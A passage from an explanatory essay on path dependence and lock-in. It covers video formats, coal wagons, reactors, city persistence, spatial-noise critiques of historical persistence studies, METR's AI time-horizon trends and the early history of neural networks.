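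Arthur had suggested a different explanation, that rental shops stocked more films in the leading format, which attracted more buyers to it. Puffert reports that Michael Cusumano and colleagues examined this in 1992 and found that it explains why Sony eventually gave up on Betamax, but that VHS already had a strong lead when the rental market emerged. They traced that lead to VHS's longer playing time and to decisions by JVC and its allies to share the format with other large manufacturers and quickly build a lot of factory capacity. They also found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard.

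These accounts are compatible. Playing time gave buyers a reason to prefer VHS, and network effects turned that preference into a near-monopoly. It is uncertain whether Sony could have won with a larger cassette or more partners. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that VHS won separately in America, Europe and Japan, which would be unlikely if luck had decided the outcome. But the same few Japanese companies supplied all three markets, so the three wins were not independent. At most, the case shows that Betamax might have won, and it gives no support to the idea that people got stuck with a worse format.

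### Coal wagons and nuclear reactors

Britain's small coal wagons are the strongest candidate for a remediable error. Until the middle of the twentieth century, British trains carried coal in small, old-fashioned wagons, many of which belonged to the collieries. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them as early as 1915. Puffert describes a later dispute between two economic historians, Van Vleck and Scott, about whether the wagons made sense. Van Vleck defended them because they let coal users take small deliveries and saved on road haulage. Scott replied that few users benefited from small deliveries, and that poor brakes, poor lubrication and scattered ownership made the wagons very inefficient. He estimated that larger wagons under the railways' own control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent a year.

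The railways didn't make the investment because they would have received too little of that return. They could save little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons, which belonged to many different owners. Nineteenth-century regulations, which had once protected collieries from exploitation by the railways, also obliged the railways either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to pay the owners heavy compensation. After the Second World War the government nationalised both industries, and the railways then replaced the wagons.

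This comes close to what Liebowitz and Margolis said nobody had found. The alternative existed, its advantages were large, and a change of ownership made it possible. But applying their test strictly also requires knowing the cost of changing the law and the ownership of two industries, which Scott did not estimate.

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that this design became dominant because of the Cold War. Engineers had developed it for American submarines, and the US government promoted it because it was ready and the government wanted to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear energy quickly. Engineers then learned more from each light-water reactor they built, which made the design the rational choice for later buyers.

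Puffert reports Cowan's view that there are sound scientific reasons to think other reactor designs might have become better than light water with equal development. Canada built reactors that used heavy water, and Britain built reactors cooled by gas, but neither design had as much investment or experience behind it, and we cannot observe what they would have become. Liebowitz and Margolis call arguments of this form "hypothetical path dependence" and object that nobody can refute them. Cowan's history is still convincing about the mechanism, which is that a government in a hurry can choose a design before engineers have had time to compare the options. That mechanism would matter even if light water had turned out to be the best design.

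### Running a market more than once

Each of these cases happened once. To see whether the winner won by chance, we would like to rerun the market with the same products and different early buyers. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

The researchers built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The website randomly assigned each visitor either to an independent group, which saw only the names of bands and songs, or to one of eight "worlds", which also showed how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, so any large difference between them had to come from who arrived early and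 what they chose.

The independent group's rankings measured how much people liked each song when they could not see others' choices. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of the song "Lockdown", which ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the independent group's top five had only a 50 per cent chance of reaching the top five in a world where people could see the download counts. When the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over the page, the gap between hits and failures widened and the hits became harder to predict.

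This is much better evidence of contingency than any historian can get from a single market. It is weaker evidence of lock-in, because nobody had to give up one song to download another, and a song, unlike a telephone, doesn't become more useful as more people have it. People used the counts as a hint about which songs to try.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether a market can recover from a bad start. They let songs build up real popularity among some of their 12,207 participants, then reversed the download counts so that the most popular songs appeared to be the least popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs climbed back over time. People also downloaded fewer songs overall than in a market with accurate counts, so the false start made the market less useful to them.

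Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested for lock-in to an inferior product by having participants choose repeatedly between competing platforms. No group got stuck on the worse one. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog post defending QWERTY, quotes their conclusion that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because players could switch in the next round without replacing a machine or relearning a skill. It does show that network effects alone need not trap people when the better option is visible and switching is easy.

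### Cities, portages and an airport

Economists who study cities have looked for shocks to whole regions that offer a test similar to the music experiment. They want to see whether people and businesses go back to where they were after the shock has passed.

Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, used the Allied bombing of Japan to test whether chance and increasing returns had decided which Japanese cities were large. If they had, a shock of this size should have permanently changed the cities' relative sizes. The raids destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 cities, and some cities lost as much as half their population to death and flight, while others were almost untouched. Davis and Weinstein compared 114 cities before and after the war and found that those that lost the most grew fastest afterwards. The typical city regained its relative size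 within about 15 years, and even Hiroshima was back on its pre-war trend by around 1975. In a 2008 follow-up on eight manufacturing industries, they found that cities also tended to recover the industries they had before.

Davis and Weinstein take this as evidence that the lasting features of a place, such as a harbour or a coastal plain, determine where cities grow. But many of the advantages the cities had built up over their history also survived the bombing. Survivors still owned their land, had relatives and customers in the city, and expected others to return. In Arthur's model, a technology that loses part of its lead still attracts everyone if enough of the lead remains. Osaka was still far larger than most Japanese towns after the war, so we would expect it to recover whether geography or lock-in determines where cities grow.

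Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin separated the two in *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012) by studying places whose natural advantage had disappeared. Before canals and railways, boats going up an American river had to stop at the first falls or rapids, where porters carried the goods around the obstacle. Towns grew up at these portages to serve the traffic. In the south-eastern United States, the falls lie along a geological boundary called the fall line, and Richmond in Virginia and Augusta in Georgia stand where rivers cross it. Hardly anyone has needed to carry cargo around the falls for more than a century.

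Bleakley and Lin compared these crossings with other places along the same rivers and along the fall line. Population still clusters at the crossings, and more so where the river drains a large area upstream, which would once have supplied more traffic. The most likely reason is that people and firms gain from being near each other. The towns did not fall back towards the population levels around them as their old buildings and roads wore out, as they should have if those investments were the whole explanation.

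The portage towns therefore show that a town can outlast the original reason for its location, but not that the location could easily have been different. The position of the falls was fixed, so a well-informed observer in 1700 could have guessed where the towns would grow. We also can't say that the towns are in the wrong places, because nobody knows how productive Richmond's people would be 50 miles away.

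*History and Industry Location* (2011), by Stephen Redding, Daniel Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf, describes a case in which the outcome did change. Before the Second World War, Berlin had Germany's largest airport. After the country was divided, West Berlin was an enclave inside East Germany that West Germany's airline could not serve, and Frankfurt became the main West German hub. If Berlin's earlier position had reflected a lasting advantage, traffic should have begun to return after Germany reunified in 1990.

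Redding and his co-authors followed passenger numbers at the main German airports up to 2002 and found no movement back to Berlin. They then checked whether Frankfurt had become the better location. Much of its lead came from passengers changing planes, who could have changed elsewhere. They estimated that the two cities' locations made only a small difference to passenger numbers, compared with the cost of building a new hub. The study covers only the first twelve years after reunification, which is a short time for a hub to move, but in 2024, four years after Berlin opened a new airport, Frankfurt still handled more than twice as many passengers as Berlin.

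Japan's cities returned to their earlier pattern, but Germany's air hub stayed in Frankfurt instead of returning to Berlin. One reason is that the bombing was over in months and people could plan to go home, whereas the division of Germany lasted four decades, long enough for Frankfurt to build the runways, terminals and connecting flights of a hub. Another reason is that a country has room for many large cities but gains from concentrating its connecting flights at one airport. A half-destroyed city can regain its size without any other city shrinking, but Berlin could regain the hub only if the airlines left Frankfurt, and no airline would gain by moving first.

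Settlement patterns survived both at the portages, where people stayed after the original reason for settling disappeared, and in Japan, where many people left but the reasons for living there remained. Neither study therefore shows how many other patterns were possible. The airport case does show an alternative, because Frankfurt and Berlin were both workable locations and historical events determined which one was used. But it is probably a first-degree case in Liebowitz and Margolis's classification, since Frankfurt serves passengers about as well as Berlin would.

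### What it takes to establish lock-in

A researcher who claims that people are locked in to a worse technology needs a feasible alternative that fits the claim. If she argues that the first users chose badly, the alternative has to be something they could have bought at the time, judged by what they could have known about it then. An argument that today's users should switch requires an alternative they could adopt now. Much of the argument over QWERTY went wrong because people used a keyboard from 1932 to represent the alternatives of the 1890s.

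She also needs to identify a mechanism and show that it operated while the outcome was still open. Rental shops did reinforce VHS, but they came too late to explain its lead. For the keyboard, it would be useful to have records showing who taught typists, on which machines, and whether manufacturers changed their layouts because customers asked for QWERTY or because it worked better. Without such evidence, she can't tell whether a standard won because people preferred it or because others already had it.

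Evidence on switching costs then shows whether users are locked in or content with what they have. A researcher has to show that the costs are large enough to stop each user from leaving alone, and compare them with what everyone would gain by leaving together. Scott's work on the coal wagons is the best model here, because he estimated the gain to society and explained why the railways could not collect it. Strong's trial is evidence against lock-in to QWERTY. The General Services Administration employed the typists and bought their machines, so if it could not recover the cost of retraining them, poor coordination among users did not keep them on the old keyboard.

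## How does the length of the period studied change the explanation?

A researcher who studied video recorders only from 1985 onwards might credit rental shops with the lead of VHS, but VHS was ahead before the rental market existed. The period studied would start too late to include the cause. A period can also be too long. A place today may resemble the same place in 1500 for reasons that a researcher cannot find by comparing only those two dates.

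### Fast and slow causes

Pierson (2003) sorts explanations by how long the cause takes to build up and how long the outcome takes to unfold, using examples from nature.

| | Outcome unfolds quickly | Outcome unfolds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause builds up quickly** | Tornado | Meteorite strike and mass extinction |
| **Cause builds up slowly** | Earthquake | Global warming |

The weather that produces a tornado develops within days and the damage takes minutes, so a study of one week can cover both cause and effect. An earthquake is just as sudden, but the strain that causes it builds up in the rock over decades or centuries. A meteorite hits in an instant, but the extinctions it causes may take far longer. Global warming has slow causes and slow effects, since greenhouse gases accumulate over generations and the oceans and ice sheets respond gradually.

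Someone who studies only the week of an earthquake will miss its cause, which built up over a much longer period. Studying only the week of a meteorite strike will reveal the cause but miss most of the outcome. George Stephenson's choice of gauge is like the meteorite, because one engineer's decision was followed by two centuries of track. Pierson complains that social scientists tend to study everything as if it were a tornado, whose cause and outcome both unfold quickly.

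*The Study of Policy Development* (Pierson, 2005) describes slow causes that studies of short periods miss. Some are cumulative, like the ageing of a population. Some have little effect until they reach a threshold. Causal chains take time because each step has to happen before the next can begin. Other conditions make a change possible in any one period but not certain, so several periods may pass before it happens. For example, if an institution has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, there is a 73 per cent chance that a three-year study will record no collapse. Its author may then conclude that the institution is secure, although the chance that it collapses within 20 years is 88 per cent.

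Pierson's main historical example is Doug McAdam's account of the American civil rights movement. A study of the mid-1950s would focus on the Supreme Court's 1954 *Brown* decision against segregated schools and the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56. McAdam gives more weight to the decline of the cotton economy in the quarter-century after 1925. That decline weakened the forces opposed to Black protest and set off migration that helped Black churches, colleges and southern chapters of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People to grow. The court ruling and the boycott mattered, but organisations capable of using them already existed.

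The period studied can also end too early. The political scientist Eric Patashnik followed three American reforms that had surprised observers by defeating well-organised interests: airline deregulation, the Tax Reform Act of 1986 and the farm subsidy reform of 1996. A study that ended with the votes in Congress would have counted all three as successes, but only airline deregulation lasted. Concentrated interests gradually undercut the other two. We can therefore infer little about how long a reset will last from how long it took to decide.

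The most serious mistake in studying too short a period is to reverse cause and effect. American employers strongly opposed public health insurance but largely supported public pensions. Someone studying a single vote would naturally treat these opinions as causes of the policy. Jacob Hacker followed both policies over roughly five decades and found that early differences between them had changed what employers thought they could get and, gradually, what they wanted.

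### A threshold and three shocks

A small calculation shows how much a threshold can mislead. Suppose that public pressure to reform a law starts at 0 and rises by 1 every year, and that the legislature acts as soon as the total reaches 30. Scandals break in years 5, 15 and 27, and each adds 4 to the pressure for that year only.

| Year | Slow pressure | Scandal | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
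| 5 | 5 | 4 | 9 | No change |
| 15 | 15 | 4 | 19 | No change |
| 27 | 27 | 4 | 31 | Reform |
| 30, if there is no scandal in year 27 | 30 | 0 | 30 | Reform |

A study of years 26 to 28 would find a quiet year, then a scandal and a new law, and would attribute the law entirely to the scandal. Yet this scandal was no bigger than the two that led to no reform, and it brought the law forward by only three years, because the legislature would otherwise have acted in year 30. Without the slow rise, the total would never exceed 4 and the law would stay as it was, even with the scandals.

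The scandal explains why the legislature acted in year 27 instead of year 30, but not why the law changed at all. Those three years could matter a great deal to anyone the old law was harming. Campaigners who relied on the short study would conclude that they needed a scandal, but acting on that conclusion in year 5 would not have changed the law.

The result also depends on how long a shock's effect lasts. If each scandal adds 4 permanently, the total reaches 30 in year 22, seven years after the last scandal. Someone studying only years 21 to 23 would see no scandal and might attribute the reform entirely to the slow trend, even though the reform would have come eight years later without the scandals.

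Nobody can measure political pressure this precisely. A researcher who thinks a trigger was unimportant needs separate evidence that a slow cause was building up. McAdam had such evidence in the growth of churches and colleges. Earlier shocks of similar size that changed nothing also help support the claim, but they are easy to overlook because no reform followed them.

### How fast is AI improving?

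The starting year of a trend can matter as much as the length of a historical study. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives each model a set of mostly software and research tasks and estimates how long each one takes skilled people. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in that human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that this is not how long a model can work independently, and that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

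METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave three doubling times for the best models' horizon, depending on the first year included. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The last column below extends each trend for one year from that point.

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | about 19 hours |
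| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | about 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | about 93 hours |

The longest forecast is nearly five times the shortest, a wider spread than METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5, which runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the growth rate for 2023–2025 was within 11 per cent of the rate for 2019–2025. The two rates later diverged as newer models arrived, but also because METR changed its tasks. When it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165.3 days to 130.8. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by 35 and 57 per cent, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. METR did not retest the oldest models, so its trend line from 2019 combines old measurements with new ones.

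A short window is the right choice if the trend has changed, because older data describe a rate that no longer applies. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score rose by about 15 points a year, roughly 90 per cent faster than before. Its September 2026 update gives a similar rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, also sees a faster trend in METR's data starting in 2024. He links it to the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

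METR's figures show that time horizons have not always grown as fast as they have since 2024. Projecting the 88.6-day doubling time backwards from Opus 4.5 gives GPT-4 a horizon of about nine seconds in March 2023, but METR measured three and a half minutes.

This gap may exist because progress was slow until 2024 and then sped up. Or it may exist because METR's tasks did not measure some of the progress made in 2023 and early 2024, in which case a line that begins in 2024 starts too low and rises too steeply. A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, gives some support to the second explanation. It argues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was obviously more capable than GPT-4, yet METR's confidence intervals for the two overlap substantially.

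Short periods also contain little data. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR's first estimate of a speed-up in 2024 rested on only six data points. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress, takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing power.

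METR has since found an error that made growth look faster than it was. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a term in the fitting procedure tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. METR removed the term on 3 March, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is just under 12 hours. Without the tasks METR has made public, it drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few machine-learning problems. According to the same paper, the selection of tasks is the main source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice about how to fit the curve.

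Newer models allow a rough test of the three windows. For four months after Opus 4.5, the trends in these windows predict horizons of about 8, 10 and 14 hours, and the March correction would lower all three. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, puts Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. This favours the shortest window, but it is only one model, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It could not reliably tell a horizon of 19 hours from one of 93. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already described the task set as nearly saturated.

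Estimates from the longer windows have been more stable. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results file, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, with data up to April 2026. Since two different measures show a speed-up around 2024, a forecast based only on the trend since 2019 probably underestimates the pace of progress. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. Forecasters can guard against choosing a convenient window by showing results for several starting years and justifying their preferred year by something other than the slope of the line, such as the introduction of a new training method.

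### Jumping over centuries

Some economists measure a characteristic of a place as it was centuries ago and test whether it predicts its income or attitudes today. In *Reversal of Fortune* (2002), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson reported that among the places Europeans colonised, those that were more prosperous in 1500 tend to be poorer now. They attribute this to lasting differences in institutions. Europeans protected private property in some colonies and set up institutions to extract wealth in others.

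In *The 'reversal of fortune' thesis and the compression of history* (2008), the economic historian Gareth Austin objects that this leaves out too much of what happened in between. He argues that the three authors oversimplify the causes by compressing different periods and paths into one. He agrees that economists should test theories of growth over long periods, and credits them with bringing development economics and economic history together.

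Austin takes several of his examples from Africa. In colonies with few European settlers, unlike those with many, governments had an interest in supporting African farmers and traders instead of simply taking from them. Nathan Nunn had extended the institutional argument to the slave trades. Austin accepts that the slave trades greatly deepened the poverty of many African economies, but points out that low labour productivity was one of the conditions that gave rise to them. A study that began with the slave trades would therefore risk attributing all of the later poverty to them. Austin also argues that the institutions that favoured growth in one historical setting were not necessarily the best in another.

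Austin also points out that a relationship may recur because similar situations recur, without any early event having had a lasting effect. Suppose that poor soil kept a region poor in 1500, 1700 and 1900. Its income in 1500 would then predict its income today, but making its people rich in 1500 might have had no effect on its income today. Data from two dates cannot distinguish this case from true persistence. Data from the dates in between can help, particularly if something temporarily disturbed the region, as the bombing did in Japan.

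### Testing the past against noise

Austin accepts that the relationships are real but disputes their explanation. The economist Morgan Kelly questioned whether many of them were more than coincidence.

Studies of persistence routinely report t statistics of 4, 5 or more. A t statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. When there is no real effect, an ordinary test produces a t statistic beyond 2 in either direction about one time in twenty, and one beyond 4 almost never.

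Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argued that these tests differ from ordinary ones because nearby places resemble each other. He suggests picturing the average incomes of towns as heights on a map. Rich towns tend to have rich neighbours, so the map shows gently rolling hills. A map of medieval heresy trials would look similar. If we lay one map over the other, some of the hills will coincide with hills or hollows by accident, and each coincidence will cover many towns. A test that treats every town as independent evidence will count that one coincidence many times.

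Kelly first demonstrated the problem with meaningless data. He scattered 200 points at random over a square and gave each point two values from unrelated patterns of "spatial noise", random numbers that vary smoothly from place to place. When points stopped resembling each other beyond a tenth of the square's width, about 20 per cent of tests gave a t statistic above 2. When the distance was three tenths, nearly half did, and a t statistic had to reach 5.5 to be as rare as one of 2 is supposed to be.

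He then took the leading result from each of 27 studies in four major economics journals and replaced the historical variable with spatial noise. In most of the studies, the noise often fitted the modern outcome better than the real historical variable did. He also did the reverse, replacing the modern outcome with noise, and found that the historical variables often still appeared to explain it. Only about a quarter of the results were robust. In a short column under the same title, Kelly (2019) reported that for some variables with an apparent significance level of one in a million, noise outperformed the variable more than a third of the time.

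The first version of the test was limited because Kelly usually examined the first regression in each paper, before the researchers had added controls for other differences between places. He stressed that later regressions might hold up better and that he was not trying to disprove any particular study.

In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly (2020) applied three checks for geographical trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, which left most of the well-known results statistically insignificant. His correction for the resemblance between neighbouring places substantially increased the standard errors of studies that compared places at one date, but reduced them for studies that followed the same places over several dates.

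The most demanding check is *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024), which covers 30 studies and uses regressions with the full set of control variables. In 11 of the studies, the result stopped being significant when Conley and Kelly added simple controls for location, such as latitude and longitude. Under their complete method, only two of the 30 results were significant at the 5 per cent level and two more at the 10 per cent level. If none of the 30 effects existed, chance alone would produce one or two results significant at the 5 per cent level. When Conley and Kelly split the places in each study into a few large regions, two thirds of the studies had at least one region where the effect ran in the opposite direction.

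None of this shows that history has no effect. Conley and Kelly say that its legacies may be as overwhelming as their proponents believe or as trivial as most historians suspect, and that the data cannot settle the question. Their simulations help explain why. In one, 250 towns resembled their neighbours so closely that they provided only as much information about the average as roughly 12 unrelated towns would. With so little information, a test will miss many real effects.

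Persistence researchers have a good answer to the objection that their findings reflect spatial noise when they have tested more than one correlation. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns whose residents had attacked Jews during the Black Death also had more anti-Semitic violence in the 1920s and more votes for the Nazi Party. The link was weaker in towns with high levels of trade or immigration, where we would expect local traditions to fade. Spatial noise gives no particular reason to expect that pattern, though researchers who look at enough subgroups can usually find a pattern that fits their theory.

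Attitudes can last for nearly six centuries only if each generation passes them on very accurately. If each generation's attitudes depend only on those of the generation before, a correlation of 0.9 between successive generations shrinks to 0.09 after 23 generations, or about 580 years. For a correlation of 0.5 to remain after that time, the correlation between successive generations would have to be about 0.97. A claim about such a long period therefore needs a convincing account of how people passed the attitudes on.

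Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) addresses both objections through its design. Spain's colonial government required villages within a defined area to send men to work in its mines. Dell compared places on either side of the boundary, which should have similar climate and soil, and found that those inside it are poorer today. She also used records from the intervening centuries to trace the effect through land ownership and public goods such as roads.

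In his 2020 study, Kelly concluded that even credible strategies for identifying causes tended to perform no better than naive comparisons. Researchers can answer this objection by reporting how their results compare with spatial noise. They can answer Austin's objection by documenting what happened between the two dates. The study of American portage towns also needs the spatial noise check, although it compares places along the same rivers, which should remove some of the regional trend.

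### Reconstructing the options

Research on critical junctures examines a short period in which a decision is made and a long one in which its effects unfold. There are usually too few junctures of the same kind to compare statistically, so Capoccia and Kelemen recommend a detailed narrative of each one. The researcher identifies who could decide, what they could have chosen, how close they came to choosing something else, and what would probably have happened if they had.

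The last step requires a counterfactual, a reasoned account of what would have happened otherwise. Capoccia and Kelemen limit counterfactuals to options that were available at the time and that the people involved considered. The researcher should also change as little else in the history as possible. A counterfactual about the gauge of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway meets this standard, because we only have to imagine the promoters giving the contract to Stephenson's rivals, who had planned a broader gauge.

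Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures of how critical a juncture was. The "probability jump" is how much the choice made at the juncture increased the chance of the eventual outcome. "Temporal leverage" is the duration of the effects divided by the duration of the juncture. If a two-year crisis raises the chance of a new constitution from 30 to 90 per cent, and the constitution then lasts 60 years, the probability jump is 60 percentage points and the temporal leverage is 30. Historians can calculate the leverage once they agree on the dates, but they have to judge the probabilities, and their judgements may differ widely.

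Including near misses, as Capoccia and Kelemen advise, also makes it harder to overstate a trigger's effect. In the example of the three scandals, someone who also studied years 5 and 15 would see that a scandal was not enough on its own. She would then have to ask what had changed by year 27, which would lead her back to the slow rise in pressure.

Other scholars think that too much attention to the decision makers hides the conditions that existed before the juncture. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons put more weight on these conditions, since they can determine which options are open and who gets to choose. Luis Schenoni suggests studying both a long and a short period. A war may be a long juncture in which earlier conditions explain much of the outcome, while the role of chance is clearer in a single battle within it.

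A researcher studying a recent juncture, such as the turn to deep learning in AI research in 2012, can interview participants and read what they wrote at the time. She may therefore be able to reconstruct their options in more detail than anyone can for a railway of the 1820s. But she cannot yet calculate the juncture's temporal leverage, because nobody knows how long its effects will last.

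## How much of AI's technical course could have gone differently?

Most of the leading AI systems are neural networks, programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers that a computer tunes by working through examples. When the network has many layers, researchers call the approach deep learning. Only a minority of AI researchers were interested in it before 2012. Whether AI could have taken another course depends partly on the history of computer chips and partly on how much choice people have over technology, which is an older dispute.

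### Machines, people and competition

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops in a largely fixed order and changes society as it does so. The economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", on which a society has to master steam before hydroelectric power, and electricity before nuclear power. Engineers are limited by what is already known and by what industry can make. A useful steam engine, for example, required some understanding of steam as well as large, accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had great difficulty getting a piston to fit.

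Heilbroner admitted that his evidence was not proof, and that society influences where people use a technology. Manufacturers in France and then in England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method caught on only in the United States, where labour was expensive and the government supported the method.

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the best-known case for the opposite view in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), using the early bicycle as their example. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled model because it was fast and daring, while many women and older men thought it dangerous. When the air tyre appeared in 1888, its supporters promoted it as a way to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at it until riders who used it began to win. On this view, we can't explain a design's success by how well it worked, because people first had to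 agree on what it was for.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to reconcile the two positions in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that economic and military competition selects the broad direction of technology and leaves the details open. A group can ignore a useful invention, but if a rival adopts it and grows richer or stronger, the group eventually must adopt it too or lose resources to the rival. His main case is Japan, whose rulers gave up firearms for about two centuries until American warships arrived in 1853.

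In a February 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe added an example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain kept its small local power systems, which suited its tradition of local democracy, until they became too expensive. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament had already created the board that built the national grid, so cost was forcing the change in peacetime.

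Dafoe also observes that scholars who study decisions up close tend to conclude that people had a choice, while those who study centuries tend to conclude that the outcome was necessary. Both can be right about the period they study. A group that goes its own way may not lose out to competitors for a long time, and two centuries without firearms was a real choice for the people who lived through them. Failed technologies don't settle the argument either. Understanding Society's *Technological inevitability* (2008), a blog post against determinism, cites Betamax as a technology that never reached full development. But households got video recorders anyway, so the defeat of Betamax is evidence about the choice of format, not about whether home video was avoidable.

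### What repeated invention proves

Determinists often cite inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. Heilbroner took such cases as a sign that discovery advances along a well-defined frontier. They are good evidence that no particular inventor was indispensable, but weaker evidence that the whole course of a technology was inevitable, because there is no record of the inventions that people could have made but didn't.

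The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated the statistics of repeated invention in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) with a thousand blindfolded men, each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, one man reaches for each of 368 apples, two or more reach for each of 264, and nobody reaches for the other 368. If each apple is a possible invention, 42 per cent of the inventions made have more than one inventor, but more than a third of the possible inventions are never made. With three thousand men, only about 50 apples would be missed. Repeated invention is therefore common even where people miss a great deal, and the argument that inventions are inevitable is stronger in fields with more people working in them.

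Backpropagation, the procedure that makes it practical to train a network with several layers, is a good example from AI of something invented more than once. It works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each adjustable number contributed to it. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method in 1970 as a way of tracking rounding errors, and Paul Werbos developed a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis. Others rediscovered it in the 1980s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Somebody was very likely to find it, but that did not guarantee that anyone would use it, since the earliest versions had almost no effect on AI. The inventors also shared digital computers and a good deal of mathematics, so their example can't show what would have happened without these.

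Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying. Because such inventions cluster in time, both men inferred that they have a common cause. The count also suggests that people may be ready to achieve something, such as flight, before the method is settled.

### The perceptron dispute

Early neural networks competed with symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced a simple network called the perceptron in the late 1950s. In its basic form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after each mistake.

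Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that such a device cannot perform certain tasks. The simplest is "exclusive or", in which the output should be on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are *v* and *w* and the threshold is *t*, then when both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the output should be off, so *t* must be at least 0. When one input is on, the total is *v* or *w*, so each of these must be greater than *t*. When both inputs are on, the total is *v* + *w*, which is greater than 2*t* and therefore greater than *t*, so the perceptron wrongly switches on. An extra layer between input and output solves the problem, but in 1969 nobody had a good way to train one.

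Mikel Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) found that this proof, usually said to have ended research on neural networks until the 1980s, had settled less than people later believed. Rosenblatt and others already knew that single-layer networks were limited and were looking for ways to train deeper ones. Many researchers concluded from the book that deeper networks would fail too, although Minsky and Papert had offered this only as a judgement. Symbolic AI was by then attracting most of the funding, but a few people kept working on neural networks.

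So AI researchers settled on symbolic methods before the evidence required it, much as Pinch and Bijker would expect. It's less clear how much difference this made in the long run. With better funding, Rosenblatt's side might have brought backpropagation into AI a decade earlier, but the computers of the 1970s were far too slow to train anything like a modern network.

Funding seems to have influenced the direction of AI more broadly. *The direction of technical change in AI* (Iori, Martinelli and Mina, 2021) traced how 114,670 American AI patents granted between 1976 and 2019 built on one another. Public agencies and laboratories held 929 of them, fewer than 1 per cent, and the Navy held 370 of those. Yet these patents had the strongest effect on later inventions, particularly in the early phases, and the effect weakened as private incentives took over. The study used statistical controls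 to allow for the possibility that agencies simply backed the most promising areas. However, patents are a poor record of neural-network research, because academics published most of it as papers.

### Chips made for games

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker described a different source of contingency. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals.

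Hooker argues that for decades general-purpose processors got faster so quickly that few people saw any point in paying for specialised chips. These processors were good at running long sequences of varied instructions, which suited symbolic AI. The programming languages LISP and Prolog suited it too. Neural networks mostly repeat one simple operation, multiplying and adding, on very large tables of numbers. This was slow on general-purpose processors, so networks stayed small and their results were disappointing. Few researchers used them, and chip makers had no reason to design for them.

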